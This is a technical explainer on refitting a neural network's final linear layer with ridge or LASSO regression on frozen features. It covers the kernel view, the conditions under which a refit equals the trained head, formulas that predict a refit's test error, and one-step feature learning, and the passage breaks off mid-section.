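# Ridge and LASSO regression on a network's frozen features: what refitting the final layer reveals

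## Frozen features, the kernel they define, and what a refit can show

Most neural networks end in a linear layer. The layers before it turn an input x, which might be a photograph or a pair of integers, into a list of M numbers φ(x). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The function φ is the network's feature map, and the weight vector w is its head, also called the readout or the classifier. A network that sorts inputs into C classes has C weight vectors, one for each class score. Gradient descent adjusts the feature map and the head together. If the trained network makes many errors on new inputs, we can't tell from the error rate alone whether the features lack something the task needs or the head uses good features poorly.

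One way to find out is to freeze φ, fit a new linear head (a refit) on the frozen features, and compare its predictions with the network's own. Interpretability researchers do something very similar when they fit a linear probe, a linear classifier on frozen activations, to test what information a linear function can extract from them. Fitting a linear model on fixed features is an easy problem, so the experimenter can be sure that the new head has reached its optimum, which is seldom true of a whole network.

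The result depends on how the experimenter fits the head. Suppose there are n training examples with labels y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and let Φ be the n × M matrix whose i-th row is φ(xᵢ). Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Φw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second penalises the sum of squared weights, with strength λ > 0. LASSO regression, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalises the sum of absolute weights |w₁| + … + |w_M| instead. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains that both penalties shrink the weights, but LASSO also sets some of them to exactly zero and so selects features. Ridge regression's predictions depend on the features only through the similarities they define between inputs, and the theory of refits uses this property.

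### From ridge regression to a kernel

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors. Frozen features define one directly:

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

This is the last-layer kernel, which theorists often call the conjugate kernel. On the training examples it gives an n × n matrix of similarities, K = ΦΦᵀ.

At the minimum of the ridge objective the gradient with respect to w is zero. Dropping a common factor of 2, this means

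−Φᵀ(y − Φw) + λw = 0

and therefore w = Φᵀα, where α = (y − Φw)/λ. The best head is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, and the weight on each example is its residual, the part of the label that the fit misses, divided by λ. Putting w = Φᵀα back into the definition of α gives λα = y − Kα, so α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Hence

w = Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

and the prediction at any input x is φ(x) · w = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x). Statisticians know this last formula as kernel ridge regression. The derivation, which follows Hastie, contains no approximation: ridge regression on frozen features and kernel ridge regression with the last-layer kernel are the same predictor. Solving for w without the detour through α gives the more familiar formula w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy. It requires inverting an M × M matrix where the kernel form requires an n × n one, so the cheaper route depends on whether the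 network has more features or the experimenter more examples.

A small example shows that both routes give the same prediction. Take two training points with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that Φ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with labels y = (2, 1) and λ = 1. The ridge formula gives w = (I + I)⁻¹y = (1, 0.5), so the prediction at a new input with feature vector (1, 1) is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. On the kernel route, K = ΦΦᵀ is also the identity, so α = (1, 0.5). The new input has similarity 1 to each training point, so the weighted sum of similarities is also 1.5. Without the penalty, the prediction would be 3.

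Because only K matters, very different sets of neurons can be equivalent for ridge regression. Rotating the feature space makes each new neuron a mixture of the old ones but leaves all inner products unchanged. Furtlehner (2022), in *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes*, points out that the ridge loss stays the same if the head rotates along with the features. Rotation does change the sum of absolute weights, which LASSO penalizes, so a LASSO refit depends on the individual neurons and is not kernel regression.

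### The representer theorem

Classifiers rarely use squared error. They usually train on the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy, both of which penalise a low predicted probability for the correct class. These losses give no closed formula for w, but the predictions can still be written in terms of the kernel because of the representer theorem, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) credits to Schölkopf and colleagues. Here, the theorem applies to any loss that depends on w only through the predictions at the training points. If w minimises such a loss plus λ‖w‖², then w = Φᵀα for some α.

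The proof splits any head into a part inside the span of the training feature vectors and a part orthogonal to them. The orthogonal part doesn't affect any training prediction, because its inner product with every φ(xᵢ) is zero. But it adds to ‖w‖², so the best head has none.

With w = Φᵀα, the training predictions are Kα and the penalty is λαᵀKα, which leaves an optimisation over n numbers that involves the features only through K and has to be solved iteratively. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) show that if the objective averages the loss over the n examples, αᵢ equals −1/(2λn) times the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its prediction. For the logistic loss with labels 0 and 1, this is (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of label 1. Examples that the classifier gets right with confidence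 therefore contribute little to the head, which consists mostly of the examples it finds hard. They used this decomposition to trace errors to training data. In one case, a network had labelled an antelope as a deer, and the training images that counted most strongly against the correct answer showed antelopes alongside other animals, with the other animal as the label.

### Learning features as learning a kernel

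The kernel view also describes what feature learning would achieve if the head were always optimal. The residual of the ridge fit is λα, so the squared error is λ²αᵀα. The penalty is λαᵀKα. Their sum is λαᵀ(K + λI)α, and since (K + λI)α = y, the smallest value that the ridge objective can reach on given features is

λyᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

In the two-point case this is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. The residuals are 1 and 0.5, so the squared error is 1.25. The penalty is also 1.25, so the two add up to the same total.

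This loss no longer depends on the head, only on the kernel, and changing the features can lower it. For example, we can replace the two features with a single feature whose values at the two training points are proportional to the labels, scaled so that the total squared size of the features is still 2. Its values are about 1.26 and 0.63, and the minimal loss drops from 2.5 to about 1.67. The kernel's similarity between the two points now matches their labels.

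Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, study networks trained on a reduced loss of this kind, a technique called variable projection. They connect it to ordinary training by setting the head's learning rate to γ times the features' and letting γ go to infinity, so that the head is always at its optimum. The gradient for the features is then easy to compute, because it equals the gradient of the full loss with the head held fixed. Moving the features also moves the optimal head, but at the optimum a small change in the head has no first-order effect on the loss (the envelope theorem from economics). Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, take the same limit and conclude that training the first layer is equivalent to choosing a kernel. For convex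 losses, they prove that the remaining problem is convex in the distribution of first-layer neurons, although the optimal head depends on that distribution in a complicated way.

The kernels of real networks also move towards the labels, even though their heads do not train infinitely fast. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a three-layer network of width 800 on 1,000 examples whose labels came from a single artificial neuron. After training, the last-layer kernel had a few very large eigenvalues that were absent at initialisation, and its first two eigenvectors accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels.

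However, a low reduced loss does not guarantee good predictions. The formula contains only training labels, and a kernel can align with random labels as well as with meaningful ones. Test error also depends on how the true function is spread across the kernel's eigenvectors, among other things. Ridge regression shrinks the fit most along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* (Hastie, 2006) makes this point for kernel penalties in general.

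### When the refit reproduces the network's own head

It is tempting to suppose that a refit must improve on the network, since it optimises the head directly. Under common conditions it changes nothing at all. Suppose training minimises

L(Φw, y) + λ‖w‖² + R(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights before the head, Φ depends on θ, R is whatever penalty those weights carry, and L is a loss that is convex in the predictions, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Suppose also that training has converged, so that the gradient with respect to every weight is zero.

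With θ frozen, the last term is constant and the other two depend only on w. Their sum is strictly convex in w, because L is convex in Φw, Φw is linear in w, and λ‖w‖² is strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one point with zero gradient, and that point is its global minimum. By assumption, the gradient is zero at the network's head, so the head is already the solution that a refit with the same data, loss and penalty would find. For squared error, that refit is ridge regression.

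The features may still be poor. The network as a whole may sit in a poor local minimum, or even at a saddle point, and its head will still be the best one for those features. Yeh and colleagues rely on the same fact when they prove their decomposition for any stationary point of a network with a penalised last layer. So if a fully converged network of this kind generalises badly, refitting its head on the same terms will not help.

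As a direct check, Moreau and Audiffren (2017), in *Post Training in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on two regression problems with an L2 penalty of 0.001 on every layer. They stopped training at three points and computed the exact ridge head for each saved network's features. The first problem used medical measurements from people with Parkinson's disease, and the second simulated data.

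| Data | Training iterations | Error with the network's own head | Error with the exact ridge head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 250 | 0.832 | 0.119 |
| Parkinson's | 500 | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Parkinson's | 750 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Simulated | 250 | 1.185 | 1.075 |
| Simulated | 500 | 0.533 | 0.447 |
| Simulated | 750 | 0.322 | 0.296 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors. On the Parkinson's data, the gap almost closes as training continues, as expected from the convexity argument. On the simulated data, a gap of about 8% remains after 750 iterations, but the network's error is still falling fast at that point, so training is unfinished. Surprisingly, the exact head does best on the earliest features in the Parkinson's data. Moreau and Audiffren take this as a sign that the later features had begun to overfit, or become too specific to the training examples. The evidence is weak, because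 the differences are small (0.119 against 0.131) and the results have no error bars. Still, the network's own error falls throughout, so it would not have revealed this possible overfitting.

"Converged" is a demanding condition here. For the ridge objective, the distance between the network's head and the refit is at most the length of the remaining gradient divided by 2λ. When λ is small, the head can still be far from the refit even if the gradient looks negligible. Any component of the head orthogonal to all the training features settles slowest, because it doesn't affect the training predictions and only the penalty acts on it. With λ = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.01 and the features held still, plain gradient descent needs about 35,000 steps to halve such a component. The training error doesn't change as the component shrinks, but predictions on new inputs can.

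Work that explains predictions through training examples has run into this problem. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) allows for a head outside the span of the training features. *PARIS* (2025), which uses ridge regression on frozen features to decide which training examples to discard, warns that the head from back-propagation may differ from the ridge solution. Yeh and colleagues recommend finishing training with a more precise optimiser, which they can apply to the head alone.

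If the network trained without any penalty on its head, the argument fails at a different step, because the minimum may not be unique. With more features than examples, infinitely many heads fit the training labels exactly, but their predictions differ on other inputs. A ridge refit with λ close to zero selects the one with the smallest norm, while gradient descent may have reached another. With the logistic loss and linearly separable classes, there is no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss.

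### Where a difference can come from

A refit can therefore tell the experimenter something new only if optimisation was incomplete, or if the refit uses a different penalty, a different loss or different data from the network's training. Each of these can change the predictions a lot, even in the two-point case. With λ = 1, the finished fit predicts 1.5 at the new input. A head that starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the same ridge objective reaches (0.4, 0.2) and predicts 0.6. A finished fit with λ = 3 predicts 0.75, so someone who saw only the predictions could easily mistake a heavier penalty for unfinished training.

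The effective penalty can change without any change in the settings. Many optimisers rescale the gradient and apply weight decay separately, so they generally do not converge to a minimum of the loss plus the nominal L2 penalty. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses a simple optimiser of this kind in its experiments on modular addition, the task of adding two integers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Each update shrinks the head by a fixed factor and adds a step of fixed length along the negative gradient, however short the gradient is. The head could stop changing only where the gradient balances a penalty whose effective strength is proportional to the gradient's length, so no single λ describes the whole run.

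Their refit also changes the loss. The network trains on cross-entropy, while the refit is a ridge regression onto numerical targets, 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, with the mean subtracted. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan never install the refitted head in the network, so it does not affect the rest of training, and they accurately describe it as a measure of what ridge regression extracts from the features. If the refit generalises and the network does not, the features support good predictions under ridge regression. To conclude that the network's head has just not reached its own optimum, one would have to repeat the refit with the network's loss and penalty.

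### Refits on training data and on held-out data

The meaning of a refit depends most on the data used to fit the new head. In a train-only refit, the experimenter fits the head to the same labelled examples the network was trained on, then measures its accuracy on other inputs. Since the head gets no extra information about the task, this tests whether a standard linear method could have generalised from the training set, given these features. In a held-out refit, the experimenter fits the head to labelled examples that were not used to train the features and keeps a further set for testing. This tests whether the features carry the information in a linearly accessible form at all, given fresh labels to find it with.

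Train-only and held-out refits can give opposite answers. Suppose a classifier has labels +1 and −1 and only two features. The first feature equals the true label on every input. The second, a product of memorisation, equals three times the label on the training examples and is +3 or −3 at random on all other inputs. Both features predict the label perfectly on the training examples, and a train-only ridge refit puts three times as much weight on the second because it is three times as large. On a new input, the first feature then contributes 1 unit towards the right answer and the second contributes 9 units in a random direction, so accuracy is at chance. In a held-out refit with enough examples, the second feature shows no correlation with the label, so nearly all the weight goes to the first and accuracy is close to perfect.

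So a failed train-only refit does not prove that the features lack the information. If a held-out refit succeeds, the training data may still not have been enough to use that information. The held-out refit also has an advantage over the network, because it is fitted to labels that the network never had. If those examples come from a differently balanced collection, such as one where a misleading cue no longer goes with the label, the refit in effect learns which features are unreliable.

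When the experimenter uses held-out accuracy to choose λ, the refit no longer depends only on the training data. The weights are still fitted to that data, but the choice of λ can matter a good deal when the features are strongly uneven. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid this problem by fixing a rule for λ in advance.

### The head's share of the neural tangent kernel

A second kernel common in the literature on trained networks is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures the similarity of two inputs, x and x′, as the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all its weights. Two inputs are similar in this sense if a small gradient step that changes the prediction on one also changes the prediction on the other.

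The last-layer kernel is one part of it. Since f(x) = w · φ(x), the gradient with respect to the head is simply φ(x). The weights are either in the head or before it, so the inner product splits into two sums:

NTK(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) + (the contribution of all earlier weights)

Fan and Wang write out the second part layer by layer for a network of any depth. In the notation of *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), a two-layer network with N neurons and d-dimensional inputs has N features for the last-layer kernel and Nd for the first layer's contribution, one for each first-layer weight. With C output classes, the last layer's contribution is the last-layer kernel repeated once per class, because the gradient of one class's score with respect to another class's last-layer weights is zero.

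The split explains how freezing the features changes training. Under squared error and very small gradient steps, a network's residuals shrink at a rate set by its current NTK. Freezing the earlier layers removes the second part of the NTK, so training the head alone follows the last-layer kernel, which stays constant. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of delayed generalisation, uses the last-layer kernel's alignment with the labels to measure how well the current features direct the head's gradients towards a solution that separates the classes.

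In very wide networks with a suitable initialisation, the NTK hardly changes during training. Researchers call such training lazy because the network fits the data with almost no change in its features φ. Outside the lazy regime, both the NTK and the kernel defined by φ change, and researchers have built predictors from each. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares the two. Regression with the NTK corresponds to letting every weight in the network move slightly, whereas refitting the head leaves the features fixed, so good performance of one is no evidence about the other.

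Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, show that infinitely wide networks that learn features still end up as kernel predictors if they train to convergence with weight decay. The kernel is the NTK at the end of training, or the last-layer kernel if training includes a certain kind of random noise. Their experiment used a two-layer network of width 5,000 and 300 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The network's test predictions closely matched those of the final kernel when it was trained with weight decay, but not when it was trained without it. This fits the convexity argument, because without weight decay nothing removes the initial weights' contribution to the final function.

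### The scale of the features

Feature scale affects every comparison between refits at different stages of training, because larger features make the same λ a weaker penalty. Multiplying all features by a constant c multiplies the kernel K by c². Dividing both the kernel and λ by c² leaves the ridge prediction unchanged, so the scaled features give the same prediction as the original features with a penalty of λ/c². In the two-point case, doubling the features while keeping λ = 1 raises the prediction from 1.5 to 2.4, the value the original features give with λ = 0.25.

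If the features double and the head's weights halve, the network's function f stays the same, but a refit with a fixed λ gives different predictions. Feature norms often drift during training, especially under weight decay, so refit accuracy can rise or fall over time partly because the effective penalty has changed.

One remedy is to make λ proportional to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which cancels the effect of any common factor. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do this in their theorems, where the penalty scales with the total squared norm of the training features. In their main experiments, they set λ to 0.001 times the number of training pairs, regardless of the features' size. Another option is to choose λ for each set of features by cross-validation within the training set, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to test the fit. Standardising each neuron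 separately to the same variance also cancels a common factor, but it alters the kernel itself, because it enlarges neurons that vary little and shrinks those that vary a lot. If training has made the useful neurons large and left the others small, standardising before the refit removes part of what the network has learned.

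## Predicting a refit's test error from the learned kernel

A kernel can fit the training labels closely and still predict badly on new inputs. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev et al., 2024) derives a formula for calculating a ridge refit's test error without running the refit. Its inputs are the penalty, the number of training examples, and the covariances of the features with one another and with the labels. The paper tests the formula at successive stages of training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones.

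### The formula

Assume that each of the M features has mean zero. Their covariance matrix has M eigenvectors, which are directions in feature space, and its i-th eigenvalue sᵢ is the variance of the features along the i-th direction. Suppose the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ², and let θᵢ be the function's coefficient along direction i. Direction i then contributes sᵢθᵢ² to the variance of the labels.

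In this section λ multiplies the penalty when the squared error is averaged over the n examples, so it equals the λ of the previous section divided by n. The calculation starts by finding the positive number κ that solves

λ = κ (1 − (1/n) Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ))

The test error is then approximately

[κ² Σ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)² + σ²] / (1 − γ), where γ = (1/n) Σ sᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)²

All the sums run over the M directions.

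κ is an effective penalty. With unlimited data, a ridge fit would recover the fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of each coefficient θᵢ. With n examples it recovers sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) on average, and κ is larger than λ, so a shortage of data acts like a heavier penalty. Rearranging the first equation shows that the recovered fractions add up to n(1 − λ/κ), which is at most n. The fractions are largest for the directions with the most variance. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe κ as a rescaled ridge penalty and note that it is also called the signal capture threshold. The fit captures directions whose eigenvalues are well above κ and mostly misses those far below it.

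The sum in the numerator is therefore the part of the target that the fit misses. Dividing by 1 − γ adds the error from fitting one particular sample, in which the missed signal and the noise correlate by chance with other directions.

Labels such as "even" and "odd" are not exactly linear in any network's features. Schröder and colleagues also give a more general version of the formula, in which the part of the label that no linear head could reproduce enters in the same way as noise.

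Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, had already conjectured that a refit's error is the same as if the features were Gaussian with the same covariances. They found that this held for ridge regression on the even/odd digit task with several fixed feature maps, but failed in some other situations. Schröder and colleagues proved the conjecture for cases where the examples are drawn independently, smooth functions of the features stay close to their averages, and n and M are both large and of comparable size. For a fixed λ, the gap between the formula and the true error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

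### Eigenvalue decay and alignment

Consider 400 features, 100 training examples, no noise, a penalty close to zero and a target with variance 1. If all the eigenvalues equal 1, the first equation becomes 1 = 4/(1 + κ), so κ = 3. The fit recovers a quarter of every coefficient. The numerator is 9/16 and γ is 1/4, so the test error is 0.75.

We can check this result without the formula. With almost no penalty, the fitted head is the projection of the true head onto the span of the training feature vectors. These vectors span 100 of the 400 dimensions. If their directions are random, the projection keeps a quarter of the true head's squared length on average, and the error is the remaining 0.75.

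If we raise one eigenvalue to 100 and place the whole target on that direction, with θ² = 0.01 to keep the target's variance at 1, the error falls to about 0.001. The effective penalty barely changes, from 3 to 3.03, but the fit now recovers 97% of the target's only nonzero coefficient. The table adds three cases.

| Eigenvalues | Directions that carry the target | κ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
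| 400 equal to 1 | any | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| one of 100, 399 of 1 | the large one | 3.03 | 0.001 |
| one of 100, 399 of 1 | any of the others | 3.03 | 0.76 |
| 50 of 1, 350 of 0.01 | the 50 large ones | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 50 of 1, 350 of 0.01 | the 350 small ones | 0.056 | 1.53 |

A refit's success thus depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay and on how much of the target lies along the directions with large eigenvalues, which is called the alignment of the kernel with the target. Fast decay lowers κ because the examples have to determine the target's coefficients along only a few directions, but this doesn't help if the alignment is poor. In the last row, the refit does worse than a predictor that always outputs zero, whose error would be 1. The refit can't learn most of the target in that case, and the part it can't learn acts like noise in the estimates for the directions with large eigenvalues.

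Feature learning can change both quantities. Even a single large gradient step can create a large eigenvalue whose direction carries part of the target.

The formula also accounts for double descent in refits. With 400 equal eigenvalues and λ near zero, γ equals n/400 for n below 400, so the denominator approaches zero as n approaches the number of features. With 390 examples and noise of variance 0.1, the test error is about 4, compared with 0.025 without noise. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the sample size beyond which the head cannot fit every training label exactly. A larger λ lowers the peak because it keeps γ further below 1.

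### The test on handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Schröder and colleagues gave even digits the label +1 and odd digits −1, and split the images into four sets:

- 25% for training the network
- 25% for fitting the new heads
- 40% for estimating the covariances
- 10% for measuring test error

The network had two hidden layers, each with 1,500 neurons according to the conference poster by Schröder and colleagues, but 2,352 according to the paper's appendix. In the appendix version, they trained the network for 120 passes through its quarter of the data and saved its feature map at several points. For each saved map, they fitted ridge heads with several penalties to random subsets of the refit images and measured the squared error on the test images.

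They then calculated the error that the formula gives for the same penalty and sample size. They report that it was an excellent approximation of the refit's test error throughout training and for various penalties. They show the agreement in plotted curves, and the calculation had no free parameter to adjust for a better fit. The digits are not Gaussian and the features came from ordinary training, so it was far from certain that covariances alone would be enough to predict the error.

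However, forecasting a refit's error this way took 27,805 labelled images to estimate the covariances. That is more than the refits themselves had, and anyone with that many labels could fit a head to them instead. The experiment is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that, for this task, a refit's squared error depends on the features almost entirely through their covariances.

Even before training, the network's random features gave better results than ridge regression on the raw pixels. Unexpectedly, the refits became worse early in training, then improved far beyond their starting point. Schröder and colleagues used the formula to find the best penalty at each stage, so an unsuitable λ could not explain these changes. The interpolation threshold also moved to smaller sample sizes during training, a shift the formula would produce if training left fewer directions with eigenvalues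 well above λ.

For random networks, Schröder and colleagues calculated the covariances from the weights, without passing any data through the network. Predictions made with this shortcut also matched the test errors of refits for some trained networks, which they place in the lazy regime. They also trained a network on 40,000 artificial inputs with the same variances as MNIST images. The shortcut was very accurate before training but became less accurate as training went on. They suspect that training had given the weight matrices a few unusually large eigenvalues, which the approximation does not account for. The evidence for the error formula therefore extends beyond lazy training, as long as the covariances are computed from data.

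### Estimating test error from the training kernel

The formula needs the true covariances, and a small training set gives a poor estimate of them. An older method avoids the problem. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, requires only the training error and the eigenvalues ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ of the matrix K/n:

GCV = training error / ((1/n) Σ λ/(λ + ŝᵢ))²

GCV comes from leave-one-out cross-validation. Removing one example from a ridge fit multiplies that example's residual by 1/(1 − h), where h is the weight of the example's own label in its fitted value. GCV replaces the separate values of h with their average, and the expression inside the outer brackets is the average of 1 − h.

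In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) proved that, under a condition from random matrix theory, the average is close to λ/κ and GCV therefore approaches the true test error. This means the test error is about (κ/λ)² times the training error. In the example with 400 equal eigenvalues, setting λ = 1 gives κ = 4.24. The training error is 0.043, and multiplying it by 4.24² gives the test error of 0.77.

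They tested GCV on image classifiers called residual networks, mostly using the gradient features of the NTK. Some networks had random weights, and others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For five combinations of network and dataset, they varied the sample size and the penalty and compared predicted with measured test error. The correlations ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. Estimates based on the eigenvalues alone were much less reliable, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.98. Estimates based on the norm of the fitted weights had negative correlations in all five cases, so they tended to be higher for fits with lower test error.

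Wei and colleagues then asked why pretrained features generalise better. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels decayed more slowly than those of random ones, so the variance was spread over more directions. This alone would have hurt generalisation, but better alignment more than made up for it. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the test error with the best penalty fell as n to the power −0.014 for random features and −0.124 for pretrained ones, where n is the number of training images. Doubling n therefore lowered the error by about 1% with random features and 8% with pretrained ones.

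A refit's test error can be predicted accurately and still be large. For pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, linear regression on the last layer's features misclassified 33.9% of test images, compared with 19.0% for regression with the NTK and 15.9% after further training of the whole network. Regression on the last layer's features also had the highest error of the three methods on the other three datasets tested.

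Later work by Atanasov and colleagues shows that the factor by which κ exceeds λ also links training error to test error in a broad class of ridge models, including random features. In *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) improved the guarantee for random features. Their bound on the formula's inaccuracy is proportional to the test error and does not require the number of features to grow in step with the number of examples. The proportionality matters when the test error is small. With 100 examples, an inaccuracy of order 1/√n could be around 0.1, which is 100 times the error of 0.001 in the second row of the table. They acknowledge that many nonlinear models do not satisfy the form of concentration their proof assumes, though they expect the formula to hold more widely.

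In *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about using training error. A full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels almost perfectly if the penalty is small enough, so they conclude that training error is a poor predictor of test error. In their experiments with constructed labels, test error rose as they aligned the labels with lower-ranked eigenvectors. Their objection to judging a refit by its raw training error is sound, but it applies less to GCV, which multiplies a tiny training error by a correspondingly large factor. Wei and colleagues did, however, find slightly larger deviations at the smallest penalties.

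In networks of finite width, the kernel of random features fluctuates around its average from one draw of the weights to the next. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) shows that the resulting correction to the test error depends partly on how the similarities between test and training inputs fluctuate. Kim proves that the training kernel alone cannot provide this information in general, a limit that no rescaling removes. Kim allows the test inputs to come from any distribution, while GCV relies on training and test inputs sharing a distribution. Kim leaves the extension to trained features open.

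### Why the refit needs fresh data

The theorem assumes that the feature map is fixed and the refit examples are independent draws. This assumption fails if the same examples trained the network, because the feature map then depends on them and their labels. Their feature vectors can have a different covariance from those of new inputs and correlate much more strongly with the labels. Wei and colleagues met the assumption by using networks that were either random or pretrained on different images. Schröder and colleagues met it by keeping the network's training images out of the refits.

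The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows how badly the predictions can fail. Its second feature is three times the label on the training examples but has a random sign on all other inputs. With 100 training examples, half with each label, and λ = 0.1, the matrix K/n has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, and the labels lie exactly along its eigenvector. GCV therefore estimates a test error of about 0.0001. But the head relies mostly on the second feature, so its squared error on new inputs is about 1.6, worse than always predicting zero.

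Using the true covariances does not solve the problem. On new inputs, the first feature has variance 1 and carries the whole target, while the second has variance 9 and carries none of it. With these values, the formula gives an error of about 0.009. This is correct for a head fitted to 100 fresh examples, but it does not predict the error of the head fitted to the training examples, because the formula has no term for what the features have memorised.

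Alignment measured on a network's own training data, as in Fan and Wang's experiment, needs the same caution. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in the later layers of regression networks, where the features lie almost entirely in as many directions as the target has dimensions, and those directions align with the target. If a network reaches this state on its training examples, the kernel computed on those examples will look nearly ideal, whether or not the same directions predict the labels of new inputs.

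Refitting on fresh data leaves fewer examples for training the network. Schröder and colleagues trained theirs on only a quarter of MNIST. A train-only refit avoids this problem, but its test error has to be measured on held-out examples.

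## One gradient step followed by a ridge fit

Schröder and colleagues had to measure their digit network's feature covariances before they could predict a refit's error. After a single gradient step on a two-layer network, theorists can work out what training has done to the features from the equations alone, and compare the learned features exactly with the random ones they started from. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues do this for the network

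f(x) = (1/√N) [a₁h(w₁·x) + … + a_N h(w_N·x)]

The network has N neurons, d-dimensional inputs and an activation function h, such as tanh. All weights start at random values, with each wᵢ of length close to 1 and each aᵢ of order 1/√N. The coordinates of an input x are independent standard normal variables, and its label is g(u·x) plus noise, where u is an unknown unit vector. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the target depends on x only through its projection onto u.

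Ba and colleagues hold the aᵢ fixed and take one gradient step on the wᵢ, using the squared error on n examples. They then discard the aᵢ and fit a ridge head on n fresh examples, so this is a held-out refit. Their results describe the limit in which n, d and N grow in fixed proportions.

### The limit on random features

Without the gradient step, the features h(wᵢ·x) are random, and ridge regression on them can learn only the linear part of the target. The same is true of the NTK at initialisation and of any smooth kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs or the distance between them. For any penalty, the test error of these methods is at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part, so none of them predicts better than the best linear model on the raw inputs.

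This is because independent inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. If a kernel is a smooth function of x·x′/d, its argument is about 1/√d for two different inputs. The linear term of the kernel's Taylor expansion is then of order 1/√d and the quadratic term of order 1/d, which is too small to be useful when n is proportional to d. A general quadratic function of d variables also has about d²/2 coefficients, too many to learn from that number of samples.

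The minimum error of a fixed kernel depends on the target. If g is the ReLU function max(z, 0), the linear part accounts for about 73% of the target's variance, and a fixed kernel misses at least the other 27%. If g is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve like tanh, the target's variance is 0.465 and the error is at least about 0.040, or roughly 9% of the variance.

### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

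The gradient step adds the following vector to wᵢ, where η is the step size and rⱼ is the residual on training example j:

η aᵢ × (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ h′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ

The factor 1/√N keeps the network's initial output close to zero, so the residuals are almost equal to the labels yⱼ. The slope h′(wᵢ·xⱼ) varies from one neuron and example to the next, but we can split it into its average m and a fluctuation. The average contributes η m aᵢ b to the update, where

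b = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

This part of the update moves every neuron along the same vector b, with a distance and sign that depend on aᵢ, so it is a matrix of rank one. The fluctuations differ between neurons and largely cancel. Ba and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest singular value of the fluctuations is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of order (log n)²/√n.

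The vector b is also a simple estimate of the target's direction. On average it equals g₁u, where g₁ is the slope of the target's linear part. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the angle between b and u in the high-dimensional limit. Writing v for the variance of the labels, including noise, the squared cosine of the angle is

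g₁² / (g₁² + v d/n)

For the erf target with noise of variance 0.01, the cosine is 0.69 when n = d and 0.95 when n = 10d.

After the step, neuron i receives wᵢ·x + η m aᵢ(b·x) instead of wᵢ·x. The last-layer kernel therefore gains a term proportional to (b·x)(b·x′), which makes two inputs more similar if they have similar projections onto b, the direction aligned with the target. The longer version of *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* shows that the update produces a spike, a large singular value separate from the rest, in the weight matrix only if the step is big enough. The threshold grows with the width as (N/d)^(1/4), and below it the update does not stand out from the random weights. In simulations above the threshold, the kernel's top eigenvector correlated with the labels of fresh examples, so the alignment that Fan and Wang measured after full training can begin with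 the first step.

### A small step

Ba and colleagues consider two ways of scaling the step size as the network grows. In the first, η stays constant, so each neuron's input shifts by an amount of order 1/√N, which is about 3% for N = 1,000 and goes to zero as N grows. The head can still use these shifts because they are coordinated across all N neurons.

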